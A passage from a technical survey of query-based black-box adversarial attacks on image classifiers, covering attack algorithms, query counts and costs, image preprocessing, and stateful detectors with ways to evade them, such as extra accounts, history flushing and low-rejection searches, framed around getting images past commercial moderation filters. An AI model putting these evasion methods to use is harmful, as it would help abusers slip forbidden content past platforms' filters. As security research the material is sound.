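The second step makes it possible to repeat the first. If the attack gets stuck, it loosens the limit a little and then tightens it more slowly. It ends when every pixel value is within ε of the corresponding value in the skiing picture and "dog" is still the top label.

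With label-only access, the attacker has no score to raise in the second step, so Ilyas and colleagues constructed a substitute. They make 50 copies of the picture, add a little random noise to each, and count how many the model still gives the target label. The noise pushes many copies out of the target label's region when the picture is only just inside it, but nearly all of them stay when the picture is further in. The share that keep the target label therefore rises as the picture moves inwards, and the attacker can estimate the gradient of that share as they would for any other score.

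They tested all three attacks on Inception-v3 with randomly chosen target labels, changing each pixel value by at most 0.05 of its full range, or about 13 steps out of 255. They used 1,000 photographs for the first two attacks and 100 for the third.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| A score for every label | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
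| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

These figures are from the final version of the paper. The first version had 11,650 queries in the first row, 93.7% in the second and 2.8 million queries in the third.

Most of the jump in the last row comes from the artificial score. Measuring it once takes 50 queries, and the median query count is about 54 times that of the row above. At Clarifai's 2018 price, hiding the scores would have raised the cost of a typical attack from about $28 to about $6,500, so hiding them looked like a strong defence. Later label-only attacks weakened that conclusion because they needed far fewer queries.

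### Skiers that Google labelled a dog

Ilyas and colleagues also tried the second attack on Google Cloud Vision, which returns only its top labels. The service labelled the original photograph of skiers "skiing" and "ski", among other things. After the attack, none of its labels mentioned skiing. It returned "Dog" with a score of 91% and "Dog Like Mammal" with 87%, followed by labels such as "Snow" and "Winter".

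This was the first targeted attack on that service, and it worked without a surrogate model or a list of possible labels. It also shows that an attacker can make a classifier miss what is in a picture and report something else instead. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.1 of its range, about 25 steps out of 255, which is twice the limit in the laboratory tests. The paper reports only this one success and gives no success rate or query count, so it shows that such an attack on a large commercial classifier was possible in 2018, but not how easy it was.

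### Walking along the boundary

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a simpler way of using labels at about the same time. Their Boundary Attack never estimates a gradient. It starts from any picture that the model gets wrong, which can be random noise if the attacker doesn't care about the new label, and walks towards the original picture while keeping the model's answer wrong. Each round has two moves:

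1. Step sideways in a random direction, staying the same distance from the original picture.
2. If the model is still wrong, take a small step towards the original, and keep it if the model is wrong there too.

The attack adjusts its step size as it goes. Close up, the decision boundary is nearly flat, so about half of small sideways steps should stay on the misclassified side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the local shape of the boundary, and the attack shortens them.

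The attack's final pictures were about as close to the originals as those of the best white-box attacks. It used an average of 1.2 million queries to get that close on the ImageNet network ResNet-50, whereas DeepFool, one of those white-box attacks, used about 7 forward and 37 backward passes. Most of those queries were used to shrink changes that were already hard to see. In one targeted example, the attack began with a photograph of a Dalmatian. After about 10,000 queries, the picture plainly showed a cat with no trace of the dog, but the network still labelled it a Dalmatian.

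Brendel and colleagues also attacked two of Clarifai's commercial models, one that recognises over 500 brands and another that recognises over 10,000 celebrities. The attack did not use the scores Clarifai returned. Most of the altered pictures they tried were hard to tell from the originals, though some had slightly noticeable noise. The commercial models were harder to fool than the laboratory ones. Most changes averaged roughly 8 to 25 steps out of 255, compared with less than a tenth of a step on ImageNet networks. The paper shows ten successes but does not give a success rate or the number of queries they took.

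### Getting a direction out of yes and no

The Boundary Attack throws away every step that fails, although a failure also says something about where the boundary lies. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the failures too. Their attack repeats three steps:

1. Search along the line between the current adversarial picture and the original for the point where the label changes, halving the interval with each query.
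2. At that point, query the model on many slightly altered copies, and combine the answers into a direction that leads away from the boundary.
3. Move in that direction, halving the step until the model's answer is wrong, and go back to step 1.

The second step uses the estimate

ĝ = average over u of φ(x + δu) u,

where δ is small and φ is 1 if the model's answer is the one the attacker wants and −1 if it isn't. Copies on the wrong side of the boundary count in favour of their direction, and copies on the right side count against it.

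An attacker on the boundary of the two-input model can estimate the gradient's direction even when each query shows only whether f goes up or down. It goes up for steps along (1, 1) and (1, −1) and down for their opposites. Reversing the two steps that lower f and then averaging all four gives (1, 0), which is 34 degrees from the true direction of (0.3, −0.2). Moving along (1, 0) still raises f, although the attacker no longer knows the sizes of the slopes.

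When the input has many dimensions, almost nothing is lost by seeing only labels. If the boundary is locally flat, the estimate from B labels has a cosine similarity of about 0.8√(B/d) with the true gradient, where d is the number of dimensions. Spending the same number of queries on pairs of scores gives about 0.7√(B/d), since each direction takes two queries. By this rough calculation, a label at the boundary is about as informative as a score elsewhere. Finding the boundary and returning to it after every step still takes many queries.

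The table compares the two label-only attacks against a ResNet-50, using 100 ImageNet photographs. It gives the median of the largest change to any colour value, in steps out of 255, after a fixed number of queries.

| Attack | Goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | Any wrong label | 67 | 60 | 8 |
| HopSkipJump | Any wrong label | 15 | 4 | 2 |
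| Boundary Attack | The chosen label | 157 | 152 | 83 |
| HopSkipJump | The chosen label | 84 | 56 | 23 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the Boundary Attack, which minimises the total size of the change rather than the largest single change. HopSkipJump also did better on total size, by a factor of about three for untargeted attacks after 20,000 queries.

The second row matters most to someone who wants to get a picture past a filter. A thousand yes-or-no answers brought the typical change down to 15 steps, close to the limit of 16 used in recent transfer attacks. Making the model give a chosen label is still much harder. After 20,000 queries, the median change was 23 steps, nearly twice the limit that Ilyas and colleagues set.

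*ADBA* (2024), a later label-only attack, saves queries by comparing two search directions at a single well-chosen distance instead of measuring exactly how far away the boundary is in each. In tests on six ImageNet models, it needed fewer queries than four leading label-only attacks. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts HopSkipJump to classifiers whose answers vary at random, where a single misleading label can misdirect the search for the boundary. Adding random noise to inputs, as one version of PubDef does, makes a classifier's answers vary in this way.

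### Guessing in squares

When scores are available, an attacker can do better by guessing changes at random than by estimating the gradient. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) first covers the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers the colours by the full budget. It then picks a square at random, sets each colour channel inside it to the upper or lower limit, and queries the model. It keeps the square if the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring other label has shrunk, and otherwise discards it and tries another. The squares start at about 5% of the picture and get smaller as the attack goes on.

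These guesses work much better than random noise for two reasons. First, every change uses the whole budget, as the best attack on a linear filter does. Second, the changes are square, which suits convolutional networks because their first layer processes the picture in small square windows. A square completely fills more of these windows than any other shape of the same area, so it can affect that layer more. On ResNet-50, the attack needed an average of 73 queries with squares and 339 when it changed the same number of pixels at scattered positions.

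Untargeted attacks with a budget of 0.05 took a median of 24 queries on Inception-v3, 11 on ResNet-50 and one on VGG-16, so the opening stripes alone fooled VGG-16 on at least half of the pictures where the attack succeeded. Changes of this size are visible. With a budget of 4/255, the changes are not visible, but the medians were still only 391, 213 and 115 queries, and the attack failed on at most 5.4% of pictures.

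The targeted version can be compared directly with random directions, because both were tested on the same network with the same budget and number of photographs. It always succeeded, with a median of 2,859 queries, about a quarter as many as Ilyas and colleagues needed.

Query attacks also get past defences that protect a model only by making its gradient useless. One such defence averages the model's answers over many random points around the input. It seemed to keep an ImageNet classifier 76.1% accurate under a gradient-based attack, but Andriushchenko and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 0.4% with a query attack. The Boundary Attack needed only slightly larger changes to fool a digit classifier protected by defensive distillation than to fool an unprotected one.

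The Square Attack left a well-known adversarially trained digit classifier 88.25% accurate even with 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each, close to the 88.13% that the best white-box attack had reached. Against an attacker with that many queries, hiding the weights gave this model almost no extra protection, and nearly all of its resistance came from its training.

### Surrogates as a guide

An attacker who also holds surrogate models can better choose which directions to test. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe an approach that estimates the gradient using only combinations of the surrogates' gradients. Suppose four surrogates have mutually perpendicular gradients, and one of them has a cosine of 0.3 with the target's gradient while the other three have 0. A pure transfer attack that averages all four gets a cosine of 0.15. Measuring the slope along each gradient takes eight queries and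 shows that only one is useful, and using that one alone doubles the cosine to 0.3. Eight queries spent on random directions would have given about 0.004.

The same idea works when the model returns only labels. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright mention a version of the Boundary Attack that mixes a surrogate's gradient into its random steps and needs far fewer queries as a result. Chistyakova and Pautov's attack is also of this kind.

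A surrogate helps only as far as it resembles the target. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) tested several surrogate-based attacks with a limit of 100 queries per picture. The strongest, MCGAttack, trains a generator of adversarial changes on several surrogates and then adapts it to the target. It fooled ResNet-50 on 82.6% of pictures, using an average of only four queries when it succeeded. It fooled Swin, a transformer with a very different design, on 23.8%, and its successes took an average of 31 queries. Preparing the generator took about 19 hours of computing. An operator with an unusual model therefore gets some protection from a tight query limit, at least against attackers who rely on pixel-level changes.

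### Changing the weather instead of the pixels

Song and colleagues then dropped the perturbation budget. Their own attack uses a language model to suggest realistic edits to a photograph, such as a new background, fog, or a different colour or material. An image editor makes each edit, and the attacker queries the target to find which one brings it closest to a mistake. The language model then suggests variations on the best edit, and the attack combines edits that help. The language model also rejects pictures that look implausible or no longer show the original subject.

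Within the limit of 100 queries, this attack fooled eight ImageNet classifiers on 78% to 98% of pictures. Successful attacks took 6 to 14 queries on average, depending on the classifier. The attack needed no surrogate and took about 26 seconds per picture. It worked best on the two classifiers that had been through adversarial training, fooling them on 96% and 98% of pictures, so training against small changes to pixels evidently doesn't help against changes to the scene.

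These counts are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the altered pictures can differ greatly from the originals. A language model, not a person, judged whether the subject was still recognisable. The attack also needs scores and can't be aimed at a particular new label. But someone trying to get a violent picture past a filter may accept changes such as rain in the background, and such a small number of queries would be hard to notice. Song and colleagues did not test moderation filters or any commercial service.

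Some of the edits can be reused without further queries. The researchers applied the instructions that had worked on one model to other photographs of the same kinds of object. On average, eleven classifiers mislabeled 42% to 44% of the edited photographs, depending on which model the instructions came from. These figures somewhat overstate the effect, since they seem to include photographs that the classifiers would have mislabeled without the edits.

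### How many queries an attacker must make

Each of these attacks shows that a certain number of queries is enough, but not that fewer would fail. Showing that fewer would fail requires a proof that covers every possible attack, including ones not yet invented.

*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) defines an attacker's query complexity as the number of queries the attacker needs to find adversarial examples for a given set of inputs. It considers a perfect attacker, who finds an adversarial example whenever one exists. In this setting, if the attacker needs few queries, a developer can learn a robust classifier from little data.

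Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, prove a lower bound on the number of queries needed for an imperfect attack. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task and the training method, but not the training data. After making q yes-or-no queries, the attacker must commit to a plan for altering every possible input. The plan succeeds if it fools the model on at least half of the inputs where a white-box attacker could.

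The proof counts the possible plans. There are at most 2^q different sequences of q answers, so the attacker can end up with at most 2^q different plans. Suppose that any one plan succeeds against at most a share s of the classifiers that training might have produced. All the plans together then cover at most a share 2^q · s, so to succeed 99% of the time the attacker needs

q ≥ log₂(0.99 / s).

If s is one in a million, the bound guarantees only that the attacker needs 20 queries. For it to guarantee 1,000 queries, s has to be about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. So the bound is useful only if the decision boundary varies enormously with the training data.

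Głuch and Urbanke found two artificial cases where it does. One is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. On data spread along two parallel lines, the attacker needs a number of queries proportional to the number of training examples, because finding the boundary in one place gives almost no information about where it lies elsewhere. The other is a simple neural network that separates two concentric spheres, where the number of queries needed grows in proportion to the number of input values. They also discuss why linear classifiers and neural networks might be much less secure than nearest-neighbour classifiers against an attacker with few queries.

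Neither result gives the operator of an image filter a query count to rely on. Both tasks are far simpler than recognising photographs, and the attacker in the proof has to fool the model on half of all vulnerable inputs with a plan fixed in advance. A harasser who wants to post one picture has a much easier task, which might take fewer queries than this bound.

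## Whether attacks survive a real service's image handling, query limits and monitoring

Researchers usually measure query counts in a laboratory setting where the attacker can send pixel values directly to the model, always gets an answer, and is not monitored. A commercial service receives an image file, which it decodes, resizes and perhaps crops before passing it to the model. It may also charge for queries or limit them, and it can record who sent what. Any of these differences could make an attack that works in the laboratory fail in practice.

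### Resizing, rounding and compression

Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *Distributed Black-box Attack*, fault some earlier tests of query attacks for shrinking the picture to the model's input size before altering it. An outsider may not know that size, and the service shrinks the picture after the upload. A real attacker therefore has to alter the full-size picture, which has far more values to search, and the shrinking then discards or blends many of the changes.

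The other fault is that many tests give the model the exact altered values instead of saving them to an image file first. An image file normally stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and JPEG compression also discards fine detail, which can include part of the perturbation. Some attacks even send values below 0 or above 255. The Bandits attack, which uses its earlier gradient estimates to guide later ones, does this while it searches.

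Rounding pixel values can be enough to make an attack's queries useless. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) reports that the random-direction attack of Ilyas and colleagues probes the model by default with noise of about 0.001 of the pixel range. That is a quarter of one step on the 255-step scale. If the image's values start on whole steps, rounding removes the noise from about 95% of them. The attacker can use larger noise, though this makes the gradient estimate rougher, and Ilyas and colleagues did succeed against Google Cloud Vision.

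To measure the effect, Wu and colleagues built DeepAPI, an image-classification service on Microsoft's Azure cloud that accepts encoded image files and offers three public ImageNet networks. They attacked the networks through DeepAPI and on local copies, using 1,000 photographs, one from each ImageNet class. The attacker could change each pixel value by at most 0.05 of its range and make up to 1,000 queries per photograph.

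Wu and colleagues tried three attacks. SimBA, which changes one randomly chosen pixel at a time and keeps the changes that lower the score, succeeded about 5% of the time against both the local models and DeepAPI. Such a low success rate leaves little room for a drop, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of image handling. The Square Attack succeeded less often against DeepAPI than against the local models and needed more queries. The success rate of the Bandits attack fell significantly. The paper shows these two drops in charts, without exact figures. Wu and colleagues attribute the Bandits result to resizing, which leaves many pixels of the large picture with no effect on the small one, so the attack measures a slope of zero at those pixels.

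The "cloud API" in these results is DeepAPI, not a commercial product. Wu and colleagues queried the commercial services Google Cloud Vision and Imagga only to measure response times. Their 2025 workshop paper, *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, concludes that black-box attacks are less effective against cloud services than research papers suggest. The DeepAPI experiment supports a narrower claim, that ready-made attacks become less effective when they don't account for how a service processes images. It doesn't show how well Google's own image processing would protect its service, or whether an attacker could adapt to such processing.

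### Attacks that allow for the image handling

An attacker who knows how the service prepares an image can recover much of the effectiveness the attack loses to that preparation. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) put various preparation steps in front of an ImageNet classifier that returned only labels, then compared ordinary attacks with versions that took those steps into account.

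Suppose the service shrinks a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 224 by 224 by keeping about one pixel in 21 and ignoring the others. An ordinary attack spreads its changes over all the pixels, so most of them do nothing. The informed attacker shrinks the picture first and attacks the small version. When that works, the attacker computes the smallest change to the large picture that will shrink to the same result. If M is the table of weights that the service uses to shrink a picture, xₒ the large original, xₘ its small version and xₘ′ the altered small version, the answer is

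xₒ′ = xₒ + M⁺(xₘ′ − xₘ),

where M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, which turns a change in the small picture into the smallest matching change in the large one. Cropping is simpler still, because the attacker can leave the discarded edges alone. Compression and rounding have no such exact solution, so there the attack steers its random directions towards changes that survive.

The table gives the average size of the change that an untargeted HopSkipJump attack needed, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A smaller number means a better attack.

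| What the service does to the picture | Ordinary attack | Informed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.6 | – |
| Crops from 256 to 224 pixels a side | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Shrinks from 1,024 to 224, keeping single pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Shrinks from 1,024 to 224, blending neighbours | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Reduces each colour to 16 levels | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| Compresses as JPEG at quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

Sitawarin and colleagues conclude that a single preparation step can make an attack up to seven times less effective, which is the ratio of 25.5 to 3.6. Much of that ratio comes from measuring the total size of the change to the picture. A picture with 1,024 pixels a side has 21 times as many values as one with 224, so the same faint noise on every pixel has a total size 4.6 times as large. This accounts for the whole of the third row. Averaged over all the colour values, a change of 3.6 in the small picture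 and one of 16.5 in the large picture both come to about 2.4 steps out of 255. Blending neighbouring pixels does make the attack harder, but only by a factor of about 1.5 on this scale. The preparation step therefore hinders an attacker who can accept faint noise across the picture less than the sevenfold figure suggests.

The attacker still has to find out how the service prepares images. Sitawarin and colleagues start by finding two pictures that differ by one step in one pixel but get different labels, which takes about 40 queries. The pair is so close to the boundary between the labels that almost any further change disturbs them. The attacker then guesses a preparation method and changes both pictures in a way that this method would erase. If the labels stay the same after several such changes, the guess is probably right. On models hosted by Hugging Face, a site where developers share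 models, this took an average of 49 queries for common resizing methods and 632 when the attacker had to consider every size from 200 to 800 pixels. The attacker has to do this only once per service.

Several image-processing steps in a row protect better than one. When the researchers combined shrinking, cropping and JPEG compression, an ordinary targeted attack had to change each colour value by about 41 levels on average and an informed one by 22, compared with 13 against the model without these steps. The researchers took all these measurements on a classifier they ran themselves. They used Hugging Face only to test how well they could guess a model's processing settings, which suited the test because most models there have published settings to check the guesses against.

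### A commercial filter

In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) attacked a commercial detector of nudity and adult content. It rates each picture from 1 to 5, and they counted a 4 or 5 as a rejection. They used 200 ImageNet photographs that another filter had confidently rated as explicit, so that they didn't have to collect new explicit pictures.

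The RayS attack raises or lowers every colour value by the same amount and measures how large that amount must be before the filter accepts the picture. It then reverses the direction of the change in one block of the picture at a time and keeps each reversal that reduces the amount needed. After about 225 queries, the median picture got past the filter with a change of 32 steps per colour value. The researchers say such changes are noticeable but leave the pictures explicit.

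This is much better evidence about commercial services than the single picture that Ilyas and colleagues got classified as a dog or Brendel and colleagues' ten successes. It also supports part of Wu and colleagues' complaint. Against an ordinary ImageNet classifier, RayS reduced the change to 8 steps with 328 queries. Debenedetti and colleagues suspect that rounding explains the difference. RayS searches for small improvements, and a service that accepts only whole steps hides any improvement smaller than one step. Commercial image handling seems to have made the attack less precise but not stopped it.

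Transfer attacks have also survived real services' image handling. In the 2026 attacks on commercial models that read images, the finished pictures went through the companies' own services, and the models gave wrong descriptions despite any resizing or compression those services applied. The attacks randomly crop and resize the picture while building it, which probably helps.

### What the queries cost in money and time

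Clarifai, Google and Microsoft typically charge $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, according to *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023). Wu and colleagues report that a reply takes between half a second and two seconds. The table calculates the cost and duration of several attacks from their query counts, using the lower price and both reply times. It assumes the attacker waits for each reply before sending the next picture.

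| Attack | Queries | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene edits by Song and colleagues | 14 | 1 cent | 7–28 seconds |
| RayS on the commercial filter | 225 | 23 cents | 2–8 minutes |
| Chistyakova and Pautov, labels only | 488 | 49 cents | 4–16 minutes |
| Ilyas and colleagues, all scores | 11,550 | $12 | 1.6–6.4 hours |
| Ilyas and colleagues, top label and its score | 49,624 | $50 | 7–28 hours |
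| Ilyas and colleagues, top label only | 2.7 million | $2,700 | 16–63 days |

Few people would attempt the attack in the last row, but later label-only attacks such as HopSkipJump need far fewer queries, and 20,000 queries cost only $20. The attacks in the table also have different goals. For example, Song and colleagues accept any wrong label and let the scene change, while Ilyas and colleagues require a chosen label and a small perturbation. Someone who only wants to hide what a picture shows can use the cheap attacks near the top.

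Attackers can also reduce waiting time by sending several queries at once, because cloud services spread their work over many machines. Wu and colleagues found that Google Cloud Vision took 0.45 seconds to answer one query and 1.12 seconds to answer 20 sent together, or about 0.06 seconds each. Imagga took 22 seconds to answer 20, so the attacker gained little there. On DeepAPI, attacking several pictures at the same time cut the total time to about a fifth without much effect on the success rate.

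The random-direction attack can send 50 queries at once because it chooses them all before it needs any answers, while a binary search has to wait for each answer before choosing the next query. Chen and colleagues report that Google limited each user to 1,800 queries per minute in 2019. At that rate, an attacker could in principle send 2.7 million queries in 25 hours.

These constraints affect researchers more than attackers, because researchers need hundreds of pictures to measure a success rate reliably, while an attacker with one picture to post needs only one success. Wu and colleagues limited one comparison to 100 pictures because it took 120 hours, and they estimated that 1,000 could take more than 50 days. This may be one reason tests on commercial services are so small.

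### How many queries outsiders can make

The price of a query matters only if the operator sells queries to outsiders. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI, mostly in Europe and North America, about what third parties could see and do. 34.6% of participants reported that outsiders had the access needed for a black-box attack with altered inputs, and only 4.1% reported the access needed for a white-box one. Operators therefore normally hide the weights, and those that give outsiders any access usually do so through queries.

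The survey also asked how many queries an outsider could make.

| Queries allowed | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 15.6% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

(The text of the paper swaps the figures for "fewer than 100" and "unlimited", but they differ by only a tenth of a point.)

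Grosse and colleagues see a mismatch between the attacks in research and the query limits their participants reported. Of the eleven query attacks they compared, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, the range that participants reported least often apart from "more than 100,000". The mismatch is smaller than it sounds, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a service that allows a million. The larger categories add up to 24.1% of participants who allowed at least 1,000 queries, more than half of the 44.4% who allowed any.

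A tight query limit helps the remaining operators. A limit below 100 queries would have stopped every attack by Ilyas and colleagues and most later ones. It would not reliably stop the newest attacks, such as the scene edits of Song and colleagues or those that start from a good surrogate model. Another 7.4% of participants let outsiders submit inputs but showed them no outputs and gave them no other access, which prevents query attacks but still allows transfer attacks.

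The survey measures access, not successful attacks. Participants worked on AI systems of every kind, not just image filters, and only about half said they had models in production. The researchers recruited through personal contacts, social media and online communities, so the percentages are at best a rough guide to the industry.

### Recognising an attack by its queries

Operators who have to allow many queries can look for the pattern an attack leaves. Most query attacks repeatedly send slightly altered versions of the same picture, which few ordinary customers do. Stateful detection spots such a series by keeping a record of past queries and comparing the pictures. Facebook's automation layer also monitors behaviour over time, but it looks for bots and rapid queries.

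Chen and colleagues proposed the original version in 2019. It works as follows:

1. The customer sends a picture, and a small neural network turns it into a fingerprint of 256 numbers. The developers train this network so that a picture and a slightly rotated, cropped or brightened copy get similar fingerprints, while unrelated pictures get different ones.
2. The detector compares the new fingerprint with the stored fingerprints of that customer's earlier pictures and finds the 50 closest.
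3. It averages the distances to those 50 and raises an alarm if the average is below a threshold.
4. After an alarm, the operator clears the history and closes the account, either at once or after a random number of further queries, so that the attacker can't tell which picture gave them away.

If E(x) is the fingerprint of picture x, and x₁ to x₅₀ are the customer's 50 most similar earlier pictures, the alarm condition is

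(‖E(x) − E(x₁)‖ + … + ‖E(x) − E(x₅₀)‖) / 50 < τ.

They set the threshold τ so that if a customer sent the pictures in an ordinary training set in random order, 0.1% of them would raise an alarm.

The test used CIFAR-10 and targeted attacks that saw only labels and could change each pixel value by up to 5% of its range. Both standard attacks eventually succeeded every time, but they set off many alarms. The random-direction attack needed 325,200 queries on average and set off 6,377 alarms, while the Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries and set off 288. Both rates work out to about one alarm for every 51 queries. The detector needs 50 earlier pictures for comparison before it can raise an alarm, so it caught these attacks about as fast as its design allows.

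Chen and colleagues also tried to beat their own detector by disguising each query, for example by changing the brightness or running the picture through a network trained to make it look different to the detector. The best of these attacks succeeded 76% of the time but still set off 97 alarms on average. A simpler detector that compared raw pixels instead of fingerprints caught the same attack only 12 times.

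*Blacklight* (2020) presents a faster detector that often catches an attack after a handful of queries. According to Feng and colleagues, it rounds a picture's colour values, computes a short code for each of many segments, and keeps 50 of the codes. It rejects a picture if too many of its codes match those of an earlier one. It compares each picture with those of all customers, so an attacker can't evade it by opening a second account. Feng and colleagues confirmed that it completely stopped six standard attacks, but they also found that attacks adapted to such defences regained much of their success.

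A stateful detector is therefore good protection against someone who runs a published attack unchanged, but weaker against someone who expects the detector. Defences against white-box attacks also had strong early results, then did worse once researchers designed attacks for the particular defence.

### False alarms, storage and extra accounts

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per picture, a customer who sent 700 ordinary pictures would have about an even chance of setting off at least one alarm, assuming the alarms were independent. An operator who closed accounts at the first alarm would lose about half of such customers. Chen and colleagues accept that a real service may need a lower rate.

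Ordinary customers may also send more similar pictures than a shuffled training set contains. A photographer uploads ten shots of the same scene, and a video site submits one frame after another. A website that screens its users' uploads through a commercial filter may send the same popular picture hundreds of times in a day. Because those uploads all come from one account, the filter could wrongly flag the website as an attacker, and closing the account would harm all the site's users. Rejecting single pictures, as Blacklight does, is less drastic, but the second person to upload a popular picture may then get no answer.

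False alarms rise quickly as the detector is made stricter. When Feng and colleagues changed Blacklight's threshold to also catch less similar pictures, its false alarms rose from 0.2% to 0.9% of about a million ordinary images. A service that receives a million pictures a day would wrongly reject 9,000 of them instead of 2,000. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) shows that the conflict between detection and false alarms is built into such defences, and derives upper limits on the detection rates of a broad class of fingerprints.

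Storage is a much smaller problem. A customer who sent Google 1,800 pictures a minute would send 10.8 million in 100 hours. At two bytes per number, the fingerprints of those pictures would take up 5.5 gigabytes, which Chen and colleagues priced at 14 cents a month. Storing fingerprints instead of pictures also reduces the risk to customers' privacy, because fingerprints reveal less.

The length of the history determines how much an attacker can gain by waiting. If the operator keeps each fingerprint for 100 hours, an attacker who waits for the history to expire before each of 97 alarms needs 9,700 hours, or more than a year. If the operator keeps only the last 10,000 pictures, the attacker can instead send 10,000 irrelevant pictures each time to clear the history. That takes 970,000 queries, which cost about $1,500 at $1.50 per thousand, compared with about $20 for the same attack on an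 undefended model. Both estimates favor the attacker, since they assume the attacker knows exactly when the next alarm would come.

Attackers can also open more accounts. If each alarm closes an account, the best disguised attack in 2019 needed about 97 accounts for a single picture, which is a real obstacle when every account requires a credit card or a phone number. Against the same detector, Feng and colleagues later needed only two accounts for the Square Attack and three for SurFree, because these attacks usually finish within a couple of hundred queries and each account allows about 50. The comparison isn't exact, since the newer attacks accept any wrong label, but it shows how much a defence based on closing accounts depends on attacks needing many queries. Comparing pictures across all customers prevents attackers from avoiding detection by switching accounts, but it also creates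 more chances for a false match.

### When a rejected picture costs more than an accepted one

A stateful detector treats every query alike, whatever the model's answer. On a social media site, the answer itself can be expensive. A user who uploads a thousand holiday photographs attracts no attention, but one who uploads seven pictures that the filter recognises as forbidden may lose the right to post. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore argue that researchers have been counting the wrong thing. They write the attacker's cost as

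cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged the number that the filter rejects, c₀ the small cost of any query and c_flagged the extra cost of a rejection.

From published rules at Meta and Twitter, they estimate that one rejected picture is as bad for an attacker as 1,000 to 10,000 accepted ones. Meta stopped users from posting for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, and took stronger measures after that, up to closing the account. Facebook, however, allowed 1,000 photographs in an album.

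The standard attacks do badly by this measure because they work along the boundary between accepted and rejected pictures. About half of their random steps land on the rejected side, and for some attacks the share is higher. In tests on an ImageNet classifier, 84% of the Boundary Attack's queries got the answer the attack is designed to avoid.

An attack can reduce its rejections by making more queries in total. Suppose the filter accepts a picture once the change along some direction reaches 100 steps out of 255. Repeatedly halving the interval finds this point in eight queries, three of which the filter rejects. Starting from the largest change and reducing it one step at a time takes 156 queries, but the filter rejects only the last. Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt several attacks on this principle. The table shows the effect for RayS and the number of accounts an attacker would use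 up if each allowed seven rejections. The first two rows are for a change of 8 steps and the last two for a change of 32.

| Target and attack | Queries | Rejected | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifier, HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 1,789 | 256 |
| ImageNet classifier, RayS | 328 | 244 | 35 |
| Commercial filter, RayS | 225 | 172 | 25 |
| Commercial filter, RayS with fewer rejections | 311 | 79 | 12 |

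The rebuilt version makes 86 more queries than the original but triggers 93 fewer rejections, so it is cheaper if a rejection adds at least about as much cost as one ordinary query. If a rejection adds 1,000 times as much, the rebuilt version costs less than half as much as the original. It would still use up a dozen accounts for one picture, which is probably too expensive for a spammer but not for a determined harasser.

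The same idea worked much less well for attacks that keep the total size of the change small. The version of HopSkipJump with the fewest rejections reduced them from 953 to about 610, but it needed more than a million accepted queries, which would take more than six days at half a second each. Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that such attacks are worth running against a real system.

Rejections hinder an attacker only where the operator punishes them. The commercial filter in these tests charges the same for every picture, since its customers are supposed to send it explicit ones. An attacker with a developer account there can run the whole search without fear of a ban, then upload only the finished picture, which the filter accepts, to a website that uses the same filter. Only the company that runs the filter can notice the search, and it has to distinguish the attacker from a customer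 who moderates explicit pictures all day.

### Attacks that leave nothing to detect

A stateful detector needs to compare a series of queries, but a pure transfer attack sends the service only the finished picture. Chen and colleagues say their detector doesn't help against transfer attacks and suggest combining it with a model trained to resist such pictures.

They tested this combination on CIFAR-10 by training a model on adversarial examples made on several other networks, much as PubDef does, and then attacking it with examples from a network not used in the training. Untargeted examples made with the fast gradient sign method fooled the ordinary model 73.8% of the time and the trained one 14.4% of the time. The trained model erred no more often on these examples than on unaltered images, but the training had nearly doubled its error rate on unaltered images, from 7.8% to 14.6%. By the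 sceptics' calculation, an operator should accept that loss of accuracy only if attacks are frequent or very harmful. PubDef later achieved similar protection with a much smaller loss of accuracy.

The detector also continued to work on the trained model. The Boundary Attack still succeeded 95% of the time, but it set off 391 alarms. The two defences cover different attacks, so an operator who uses only one is still exposed to the attacks the other covers. Query limits and records of past queries would have made no difference to the 2026 attacks on commercial models that read images.

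Monitoring also misses people who don't care which picture gets through. Chen and colleagues note that their classifier is 92% accurate, so someone looking for any mistake can expect to find one after about 13 ordinary pictures. These pictures have nothing in common that a detector could match. A spammer with many different advertisements is in this position, and is limited mainly by the penalty for each rejected upload.

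## Whether the same holds for hosted language models

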